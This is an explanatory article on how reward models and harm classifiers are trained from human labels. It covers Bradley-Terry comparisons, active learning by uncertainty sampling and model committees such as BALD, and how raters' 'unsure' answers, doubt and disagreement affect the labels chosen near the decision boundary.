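# "Undecided" labels and the choice of borderline examples for reward model training

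## Reward models, binary labels and the choice of what to label

A reward model learns from human judgements to score the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model. Developers use the scores to train that system further or to filter its outputs. Most of the judgements are answers to binary questions, in which a rater (a person who labels examples) says which of two outputs is better or whether a single output is harmful. Sometimes the rater doesn't know. Some labelling tasks allow for this with an undecided label, such as "unsure", "about equal" or "cannot judge". Other tasks impose a forced choice by offering only the two sides.

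How often raters are unsure depends on which examples they see. Labels cost money, so developers often use a partly trained model to help choose examples, and the standard methods favour borderline ones, which lie close to the model's boundary between the two answers. Raters may well be unsure about the same examples. If so, developers spend part of the budget for reducing the model's uncertainty on questions that the raters can't settle.

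### Comparisons and verdicts

In a comparison task the rater reads a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks one. (Developers also give this job to prompted language models, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes.) The most common kind of reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every output a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, this becomes

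P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

and r is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, since adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is −log P(the rater's choice). If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when the label is B.

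If 100 raters compare the same two outputs and 73 pick A, the total loss over the 100 labels is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.73, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(73/27), or about 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states more generally that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the divergence between the distribution of human labels and the predicted one, so training moves the predicted win rates towards those in the data.

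The reward gap therefore expresses how often raters prefer A to B, not how much better A is. The fitted gap is huge if every rater notices the same trivial flaw in B, and zero if half the raters love A and the other half love B. When a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap grows, and the gap is limited mainly by similar pairs with the opposite label. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The formula can't represent an answer of "about equal", although extended versions of the model add a third outcome for ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limitation first.

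The other kind of judgement is a verdict on one output. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation in the usual way, as a function that returns 1 if a text is harmful under a given policy and 0 otherwise. A harm classifier estimates the probability that people would label a text 1. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe a classifier that OpenAI built for eight categories of text, including violence, harassment and self-harm.

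The loss is again cross-entropy. If y is the label (1 or 0) and p the classifier's probability of harm, one verdict costs

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and if 30 of 100 raters call a text harmful, the loss is lowest at p = 0.30. Developers can use such a classifier as a reward model, by rewarding outputs with a low p, or as a filter that lets an output through only when p is below some acceptance threshold. The second use depends on something that comparisons can't supply. Comparisons fix the gaps between outputs and leave the overall level free, whereas a verdict places a single text on one side of a line, so an error in the labels near the threshold can change what gets through.

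### The active learning loop

Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. A rater who worked through 10,000 random prompts would meet about four of the self-harm kind and perhaps two of the threats. Active learning, in which a model helps to choose its own training examples, is the standard answer to this sort of waste. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the most common form, which runs as a loop:

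1. Developers collect a large pool of unlabelled examples and get labels for a small starting set.
2. They train a model on the labelled set.
3. They run the model over the pool and rank the examples with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label on each example would be.
4. Raters label the examples at the top of the ranking.
5. The developers add the new labels to the labelled set, retrain the model and go back to step 3.

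The simplest acquisition rule is uncertainty sampling. For a yes-or-no question, it selects the examples whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. Labels for these examples help to locate the boundary between the two classes, while labels far from the boundary mostly confirm what the model already predicts. Settles gives an example with 400 artificial points from two overlapping classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on 30 labels chosen near the boundary reached 90%. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random choice and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

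Markov and colleagues selected texts through three parallel streams: random samples, texts with a high harm score, and texts with scores closest to 0.5. Active learning gave them up to 22 times as many undesired samples as they would otherwise have found. They described the lines between their categories as "inherently subjective", and they held regular sessions to review ambiguous cases and rewrite the labelling instructions to address them.

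When applied to comparisons, the same rule selects the pairs that the current model rates as closest to equally good, because a predicted probability of 0.5 means a reward gap of zero. *CoAct* (2026) includes this method among its baselines. The method draws a batch of pairs from the pool, sends the least certain ones for labelling, retrains the model and repeats. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, develop a theory for it from the premise that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore informative to label. They estimate each pair's reward gap with a confidence interval, then rank the pairs by the half-width of the interval minus the absolute size of the estimated gap. This score is the amount by which the half-width must shrink before the interval excludes zero. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.5 scores 0.3 and is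 a candidate for labelling. A pair with a gap of 3 and a half-width of 2 scores −1. Its estimate is much less precise, but the interval already excludes zero, so the winner is clear.

Raters in this theory can answer only A or B, and the analysis assumes that no pair in the pool is an exact tie. In an example that Zhao and Jun analyse, one pair has a small true gap ε, and the number of labels required grows roughly as 1/ε². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of labels, and no number of labels would resolve an exact tie. Under Bradley-Terry, a true gap of 0.2 means that raters pick the better output only 55% of the time, so the rule concentrates labels on the pairs where a single label is the weakest evidence of what people prefer. That can still be the best use of a limited number of labels if the aim is to get every pair in the right order, but it is harder to defend if some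 pairs have no right order.

(Active selection may also bring less than it used to. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a method of this family on modern language models against random choice at equal labelling budgets, and its title gives the result.)

### Whose uncertainty?

A score near 0.5 can have different causes. Suppose a chatbot is asked for a short story and writes one in which a teenager skips meals for a week and is proud of it, and a harm classifier gives the text 0.5.

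Perhaps the training set contained hardly any stories about food. If the developers retrained the classifier from a different random start, the score might be 0.2 or 0.8. This is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels on similar stories would reduce it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes it as the kind that resolves in the light of new data. A common way to measure it is to train a committee of several models on the same task and see how much their scores differ. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this with little compute by using several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model.

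The story may also cause rater uncertainty, which is one person's doubt about the right label. A rater may be unsure whether the scene is a warning or an advertisement, because that depends on how the story continues.

Rater disagreement occurs when, for example, ten raters read a story about an eating disorder and five label it "harmful" and five "not harmful", all without hesitation, because they hold different views about fiction and eating disorders. Labels on a thousand more stories of the same kind might leave the classifier's score for this one at 0.5, with every member of a committee of classifiers now agreeing on that score.

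Most machine learning research divides uncertainty into two types, though the standard introduction, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), says "at least" two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that no further training removes. A rater's doubt and disagreement between raters both count as aleatoric, because both of the losses above treat a label as a random draw that comes out "harmful", or "A", with some probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, explicitly assumes that this draw accounts for all the randomness in the labels and that the reward itself has only epistemic uncertainty. Ten confident raters who split evenly therefore produce the same ten data points as ten doubtful raters whose guesses happen to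 split evenly. If the developers asked the same ten people again, the confident ones would repeat their answers and the guessers would not, but a dataset with one answer per rater doesn't record this difference.

Some researchers separate disagreement between raters from each rater's own uncertainty. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what different raters believe the right label to be from how consistently each of them expresses that belief. In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) distinguish disagreement between raters, each rater's confidence and each rater's reliability, and they name borderline examples as a cause of low confidence. They still class all three as aleatoric uncertainty, and they had to run some of their tests on synthetic data because they knew of no real dataset that recorded all three. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models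 for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead merges disagreement and individual uncertainty, using the share of raters who answered "unknown" as a proxy for disagreement between raters.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a model of the situation. A coin toss, for example, looks random until somebody measures the coin's motion exactly. Similarly, the rater who was undecided about the story might decide at once after reading the ending, in which case the rater needed more context rather than more labels.

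This matters mainly if models and people are unsure about different things. The evidence on that is mixed, according to the review of earlier studies in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025). The clearest recent numbers are for images. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight classifiers on two datasets in which several people had labelled each test image. All eight classifiers agreed while the human raters did not on 50.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10H (photographs of animals and vehicles) and 33.5% of those in FER+ (facial expressions). The CIFAR-10H figure probably overstates the problem, since each image had 51 raters and one accidental click was enough to count as disagreement. The rank correlations between a classifier's uncertainty and rater disagreement, which avoid this problem, were weak to moderate,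 from 0.24 to 0.55.

The FER+ counts look worse for active learning when the images are grouped by whether the eight classifiers agreed. Raters had split on 88% of the images where the classifiers disagreed, and on 59% of those where the classifiers agreed. A committee that selected images by its own disagreement would have sent raters mostly contested faces and missed many others. These percentages may not carry over to harmful text, because the task was to label emotions in photographs and the classifiers had trained on single labels with the human split already removed.

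Training a reward model on borderline examples therefore raises the questions of whether the selection method separates the rater's doubt from the model's, and whether making a doubtful rater pick a side distorts the reward. Suppose that two of ten raters are sure the story about the teenager is harmful and eight don't know. If the eight guess at random, about six of the ten labels will be "harmful" and the classifier will learn a probability near 0.6. If they default to "not harmful", it will learn 0.2. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the story in the first case and lets it through in the second, though the raters' opinions were the same.

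## What a rater means by "undecided"

The eight raters who don't know whether the story about the teenager is harmful may be unsure for different reasons. One wants to read the ending. Another has found nothing in the labelling policy about dieting in fiction. A third has no view on such stories and isn't going to form one. If the task has a single "unsure" button, they all press it, and the developers receive eight identical labels that need different responses.

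### Five reasons for one answer

| Why the rater is undecided | Example | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides are equal | A user asks how to frighten an ex-partner, and outputs A and B refuse in almost the same words | Record a tie |
| The text is unclear | An output reads "double the dose if nothing happens", and the rater can't see whether the user asked about plant food or sleeping pills | Show more context and ask again |
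| The rule doesn't cover the case | The policy forbids instructions for injuring people, and the output explains how to poison a neighbour's dog | Change the rule, then relabel similar examples |
| The rater lacks knowledge | An output tells the user that two heart medicines are safe to take together | Ask another rater, here a pharmacist |
| The rater has no opinion | The question is whether a mild joke about lawyers is offensive, and the rater understands both the joke and the policy but has no view | Record no label from this rater |

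A practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would settle each one. Even an expert can't label the line about the dose on its own, but almost anyone could after seeing the user's question. A pharmacist could label the heart medicines immediately. Nobody can label the dog example properly until the policy's owners decide whether the policy covers animals. Ten more raters would only produce a vote on what the policy should be. Markov and colleagues describe OpenAI's regular sessions on ambiguous cases, which were a way to catch such gaps in the policy.

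A tie is easy to confuse with a missing opinion. A rater who calls the two refusals equal has compared them and is saying that the reward gap is close to zero. The rater with no view on the lawyer joke has not judged it, so if the developers record that answer as "50% harmful", they train the classifier on an opinion the rater does not hold.

Few datasets record the reason for an undecided answer. An exception is DIVE, a set of harm ratings for AI-generated images, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?* Raters scored 1,000 pairs of prompt and image on a five-point scale or chose "Unsure". When they chose "Unsure" about how harmful they personally found an image, a second question asked why. The choices were that they couldn't make sense of the image, that they lacked the cultural context, or "other" with a box for an explanation. (Gaps in the rule hardly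 arise in this task, because the raters gave their own opinion and had no policy to apply.)

The images came from an older dataset in which five trained raters had judged each one "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". To find contested images, Rastogi and colleagues counted only the "unsafe" answers, so an image that three raters called safe and two were unsure about looked the same as one that all five called safe.

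Survey researchers have a similar list. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* repeats five explanations that Krosnick and Fabrigar collected in 1997 for why people answer "don't know" when ignorance isn't the cause. People may have mixed feelings and no middle option to express them, or a neutral view and no neutral option. They may not understand the question, or not know what the points on the scale mean. Or they may want to avoid the effort of thinking. The table has no row for that last reason because developers can learn something about the rater from it, but nothing about the example.

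### Doubt and disagreement come apart

Raters don't seem to be unsure about the same examples that they disagree on, so developers probably can't measure one and infer the other. *CyberDualEval (2026)*, a test of the cyber risks of language models, reports 1,290 annotations from three people, who marked only 24 of them (1.9%) as uncertain. Yet when two of the three had scored the same item, they chose the same band on the scale just 52.5% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually by only one band.

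The pattern is similar in DICES, a larger dataset on chatbot safety. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part they analyse, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. Removing 19 raters for low-quality work left 36,400 ratings. Raters first said whether the conversation was comprehensible and whether they knew the topic, which separates some of the reasons in the table before the safety questions begin. They then answered 16 safety questions with "No", "Yes" or "Unsure".

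Aroyo and colleagues combined the 16 answers into one rating. The rating was unsafe if any answer was "Yes", unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if all 16 were "No". Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The 6% isn't the rate at which raters answered "Unsure", because one "Unsure" was enough to make a rating unsure, while one "Yes" overrode any number of them. Still, it is small compared with the high level of disagreement that Aroyo and colleagues report among the raters. The majority verdict also differed from an expert's label on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases the expert had chosen unsafe and the majority safe.

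Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, deliberately looked for disagreement. They had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from a harmless version at level 0.0 to an unambiguously harmful one at level 1.0. They chose 150 prompts from this pool, aiming to take 64% of them from levels 0.4 to 0.6. Then 100 people rated every prompt from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100.

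The ratings followed the intended harm levels fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.59). Raters disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm, at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One contested prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

The spread doesn't show whether anyone was in doubt. A score of 50 can come from a person who is certain that a prompt is moderately harmful or from one who has no idea. Li and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a difference in values, and the raters' backgrounds offer some support. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores. But demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance in the ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits included. Traits couldn't have explained most of the variance, since much of it lies between prompts, but with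 figures this low, doubt and carelessness could account for much of the disagreement alongside values.

Raters can also agree that they are undecided. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* uses "unknown" answers as a proxy for disagreement. Raters judged what restaurant reviews said about food, service, ambiance and noise, and answered "unknown" when they couldn't tell. They gave this answer for 52.2% of the labels overall, but the rate ranged from 25% for food to about 76% for noise, probably because most reviewers don't mention noise. One review reads, in full, "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible." If five raters answer "unknown" for its noise level, they agree completely, and none of them doubts what the reviewer wrote.

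The researchers trained part of their model to predict these answers, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.79 with the actual share of "unknown" answers. They take this as evidence that the model detects text on which people can't agree. However, the correlation was highest for noise and lowest for food, which would also fit a model that had learned to detect when a review doesn't mention a topic. A harm classifier trained on "unsure" answers could similarly learn to detect texts that leave out context and treat them as contested.

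Developers can also look for doubt without giving raters an "undecided" button. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong? (2026)*, a study of automated scoring in education, uses both disagreement and response time to measure human uncertainty. Three raters made each of 2,100 scoring decisions and were unanimous on 90% of them. The median response time was 4.1 seconds, but the maximum was over 24 hours because people take breaks. The researchers therefore capped each rater's longest times, compared every time with that rater's own average, and took the median of the three raters. A slow decision then suggests doubt even if the raters were unanimous, and a quick split suggests they disagreed without doubt. Long texts would also slow raters down, so the measure works best for texts of similar length.

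### Answers with no preference behind them

Some people pick an answer even when they have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this undermines a basic assumption of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model). The paper starts from Converse's 1964 finding that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers looked close to random. These people had no stable opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

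Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's preference on an example as θ, which can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that the rater has none. The dataset contains only the recorded answer r, and under forced choice r is 0 or 1 even when θ is ∅. Asking the same questions again exposes guesses, and it also gives an estimate of how common they are. A guesser repeats an answer about half the time, so if a rater guesses on a share g of the examples and is consistent on the rest, the expected share of repeated answers is

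1 − g/2

so someone who repeats 90% of their answers is probably guessing on about 20% of the examples. (This assumes that raters don't remember their first answers.)

They sort answers into four types. Developers should drop *non-attitudes* or give them less weight. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording, so developers should improve the question and interpret the answers with caution. A *measurement artifact* arises when the task is faulty or the rater misreads it, and developers should fix the task or screen the raters. Only *genuine preferences* are fit to use directly as a training signal.

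To see how common each type is among inconsistent answers, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and gave it 87 and then 54. A reader could take that answer as balanced or as evasive.

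This classification rests on the researchers' judgement and depended heavily on the content of the prompt. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or writing tasks. Questions about harm are more like the second group, so the PRISM cases are better evidence that raters improvise their views on such questions than that they have none.

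Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed the harm ratings in PluriHarms using three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average score for the reactor prompt also fell, from 80 to 65, so raters as a group apparently saw a difference between the two wordings, and some of the individual gaps may be reasonable.

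Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, giving harm scores 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When they removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts. In the detailed results, the 13 points is the gap between the two halves, though they describe it in the abstract as an effect of removing raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half the gap, or 6.6 points.

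In this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to that rater's baseline. They didn't use repeated questions. But the prompts in PluriHarms range from harmless to severe by design, so a careful rater who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one will also have a high variance within the theme. Some of the raters they removed may have been the discerning ones, and if so, the filtered verdicts would be worse. Some verdicts would also have flipped whichever raters they had removed, because most PluriHarms prompts are near the middle.

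Both datasets use rating scales, so they don't test forced choice directly. A PluriHarms rater with no preference could answer 50 instead of having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model. Their argument still supports offering an "unsure" option, because a non-attitude is easiest to catch before it becomes a label. They also cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

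### The case against an "unsure" button

In the best-known survey study of "no opinion" options, *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. Offering the option reduced the number of answers without improving their quality. If it had removed the people who would otherwise guess, the remaining answers should have been better. People with little education were the most likely to choose it.

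Krosnick and colleagues attribute this to *satisficing*, or doing just enough work to give an acceptable answer. Some people who have an opinion choose "no opinion" to avoid the effort of working out what they think. A rater who is paid a fixed sum per example is similarly tempted to mark a long, unpleasant text "undecided."

People can also use the option to hide opinions they would rather not admit to. Berinsky found in 2004 that "don't know" let respondents avoid giving socially unacceptable answers about racial integration. Similarly, a rater who finds a racist joke harmless may choose "undecided" rather than say so. If developers then discard the undecided answers, the remaining labels will overstate how harmful people find the joke.

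In a recent reply, *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested the question again with online surveys, which are closer to the conditions of most labelling work. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half the option to answer "don't know". That half gave no opinion 15% of the time, with rates of 38.5% for the estate tax and roughly 6% to 13% for most of the other questions. Those in that half who did give an opinion were surer of it than people in the other half, by 0.2 standard deviations on average.

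Both groups were free to skip any question. In the group without a "don't know" option, people skipped 10 times out of 19,240. A labelling tool that only lets raters skip examples is therefore unlikely to reveal many undecided ones.

Among people who gave an answer, the option moved the result away from an even split by only 1 percentage point on average, which could be chance. But on five of the eight questions, the answers of poorly informed people moved more, by between 3 points (on the minimum wage) and 10 points (on the estate tax), while those of well informed people hardly moved.

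Simple guessing would produce this pattern. Suppose that a share u of people have no opinion and guess evenly, and that a share s of the others answer "harmful". The recorded share of "harmful" answers is then

(1 − u)s + u/2

and it differs from s by u(0.5 − s). If 15% of raters guess and 20% of the rest say "harmful", the result is 24.5% instead of 20%. The error grows with the number of guessers and disappears when the other raters are evenly split. However, on the remaining three policy questions the option didn't shift poorly informed people in this way. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that they may have fallen back on a rule of thumb, or that some who had an opinion used "don't know" to avoid the work.

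Both sides may be right about different questions. Most people can judge whether an insult is offensive, so an "unsure" button mainly lets them avoid deciding. But few know whether two medicines interact, and without the button the rest have to guess. The argument for offering it is therefore strongest for specialised harms. It is also stronger in labelling than in opinion polling, because a poll averages over thousands of people, while a text may get only one to three labels, so a single guess can decide the result. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* notes that survey studies still contradict each other on whether a "don't know" option affects data quality at all.

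### Watching how often each rater is unsure

Each rater in a labelling project answers many more questions than respondents to most surveys do, so if someone uses "unsure" to avoid work, it should show in their rate. Suppose that raters choose it for 6% of examples on average and that each labels 200 random examples from the same pool. If they differed only by chance, most would choose it between about 5 and 19 times. A rater who chose it 80 times is doing something different from the others. Over 20 examples, the expected number is only about one, so the rate gives almost no information about the rater.

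Aroyo and colleagues did something similar for DICES. They removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, and they counted how often each rater finished in less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues flagged DIVE raters who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times in about 50 images, among other warning signs, and then read the flagged raters' answers by hand before discarding anyone. None of their flags counted "Unsure" answers, and they allowed that "Unsure" could be a reasonable response even to an attention check (a plainly harmless image included to catch careless raters).

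A high rate of "undecided" labels isn't proof of low effort. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, offering the option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among the least informed people and by about 10 among the best informed, and many of the least informed really didn't know. If a rater was unsure about examples that the other raters found easy, and answered within seconds, low effort is the likely explanation. If the others were also slow or unsure, the problem lies in the examples. With the follow-up question in DIVE, "Unsure" is no longer the fastest way through the task, because giving a reason takes time.

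A rater who almost never chooses "undecided" may be guessing, so a rate near zero is also worth checking. If raters learn that developers penalise a high rate, they can lower it by guessing more, which amounts to forced choice even though the "undecided" option is still available. It is safer to use the rate to decide whose answers to read than to set a limit on it.

The comparison also depends on all raters getting a similar mix of examples. A rater who received mostly texts with classifier scores near 0.5 might be unsure far more often than a colleague who received random texts, even if both worked equally hard.

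## How a committee of models picks borderline examples

A score of 0.5 from one classifier could mean that a text is hard for people or merely that it is unfamiliar to the classifier. Comparing the scores of several classifiers sometimes shows which, because classifiers trained on too little data tend to give the same text different scores.

### Halving the possibilities

The method goes back to *Query by Committee* by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), who train an even number of models on the same labels and have each one vote on unlabelled examples. When half the committee votes yes and half votes no on an example, they ask for its label, retrain the committee with it, and repeat.

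Their simplest illustration is a guessing game with a hidden number between 0 and 1. If texts could be ordered by severity on that scale, the hidden number would be the policy's cutoff for harm. Labels narrow the interval that can contain the cutoff. Most random texts soon fall outside this interval, where their labels add no information, so after 10 random labels its average length is still 1/6. The committee's members are cutoffs chosen at random from the interval, and a text that splits a large committee evenly lies at the midpoint. Labeling that text halves the interval, so after 10 labels chosen this way its length is 1/1,024.

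Halving the possibilities gives one bit of information per label, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, whereas with random examples it falls only in inverse proportion to that number. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that a committee of two is enough for exponential improvement when the average information per query stays above a fixed minimum. But as the models improve, they disagree less often, so the number of random texts that the developers must screen to find one they disagree on grows in inverse proportion to the error.

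These results assume that every answer is correct and that some model of the chosen type could reproduce all of them. Suppose the line is at 0.6 and an unsure rater wrongly labels the first text, at 0.5, "harmful". The method then discards every line above 0.5, including the correct one, and the interval closes in on 0.5 even if all the later answers are correct. Raters are most likely to make this mistake on texts near the line, which are the texts the method selects for labeling.

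### From votes to probabilities

Later versions allow for labels that no model fits perfectly. Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, used committees to train a program that tags words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their measure of disagreement, vote entropy, depends only on the share v of the committee that votes "harmful":

h(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v)

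The entropy of the committee's votes is 0 bits if the models all agree, 0.81 bits if four models split three to one, and 1 bit if they split evenly. A model that gives a 0.51 probability of "harmful" and a model that gives 0.99 each count as one vote for "harmful".

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, keep the probabilities. They look for the label that they expect to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters the most. A direct calculation would mean updating the model for every possible answer to every candidate, or 200,000 times for a pool of 100,000 texts with two possible labels. However, the information that a label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the label, and for that the developers need only predictions. If C models predict p₁ to p_C, with an average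 of p̄, it is

h(p̄) − [h(p₁) + … + h(p_C)] / C

This quantity is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule that selects the example with the highest value BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The term h(p̄) measures how uncertain the label is now, and the average after the minus sign measures how uncertain it would be if we knew which model was right. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right.

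Suppose four harm classifiers score two texts. Text A is the story about the teenager who skips meals, and all four predict 0.5. Text B is "Never mix bleach with ammonia, because the fumes can kill you". Two classifiers give more weight to the advice and predict 0.05, while the other two give more weight to the lethal fumes and predict 0.95. The average is 0.5 for both texts, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. But each classifier's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for A and 0.29 bits for B, which leaves a mutual information of 0 for A and 0.71 bits for B. Almost any rater can label B in seconds, and that label shows which pair of classifiers was wrong.

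If the developers retrain on slightly different data, the predictions for A might become 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. The votes on A would then split evenly, even though nothing important had changed.

| Text and predictions | Votes | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No side | Undefined | 1 | 1 | 0 |
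| A, retrained: 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 | 2 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| B: 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 2 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Vote entropy treats an ambiguous text as a real disagreement between the models. B's mutual information is about a thousand times A's.

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing examples. Committee voting and a version of uncertainty sampling both did poorly on one artificial dataset, which had a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the classes. On real datasets, such as tumour records and images of the letters E and F, voting was often only slightly worse than BALD. Uncertainty sampling matched BALD on many of them, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. People disagree about harm much more than about whether a letter is an E, so the artificial dataset is probably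 the better guide to how these methods would behave on borderline texts.

One weakness of mutual information is that a single odd model can make it high. If three classifiers predict 0.05 and the fourth predicts 0.95, the mutual information is 0.56 bits, most of what an even split between those two predictions would give. Hino and Eguchi (2022), in *Active Learning by Query by Committee with Robust Divergences*, address this problem for a closely related rule, which averages each member's divergence from a consensus prediction. The two rules are identical if the consensus is the plain average. Hino and Eguchi point out that odd members are likely when each model trains on a random resample of a small dataset, and they replace the usual divergence with ones that give outliers less weight. In their experiments, this performed as well as the standard rule or better.

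The 0.71 bits for text B also rest on the assumption that one of the four models is right. If raters are in fact split on a text, a committee with two members at 0.05 and two at 0.95 consists of four wrong models, and a single label from a split pool will favour one pair by luck. Most of the faces that divided Singh and Pakrashi's classifiers had divided the raters too. A high mutual information is a reason to expect that an answer would be useful, but it doesn't show that a rater can give one. (Some selection methods also estimate how easy a question will be for people.)

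### Committees of reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a committee to choose comparisons for a reward model. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. The committee had three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. At each stage, the researchers drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

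For predicted probabilities, variance works much like mutual information, because

p̄(1 − p̄) − average of p(1 − p) = variance of p

and this is the BALD subtraction with p(1 − p) in place of entropy. Text B has a variance of 0.2025 and the retrained text A has 0.00025, so a rule based on variance also avoids the mistake that vote entropy makes.

Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by variance led to worse performance in some tasks than choosing them at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally estimate the value of each answer directly. Gleave and Irving (2022) later summarized these results in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, writing that the rule helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

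In some tasks, the committee did worse than random selection even with a rater that never made a mistake, so raters' doubt can't explain these failures. For this test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The human raters could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them.

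Gleave and Irving then tried committees on language, using about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the answers and let each method reveal 4,096, choosing one pair at a time from 16 random pairs. They tested uncertainty sampling, variance across the committee, and a rule that picks a committee member at random and selects the pair to which that member gives the highest reward. None did significantly better than choosing at random.

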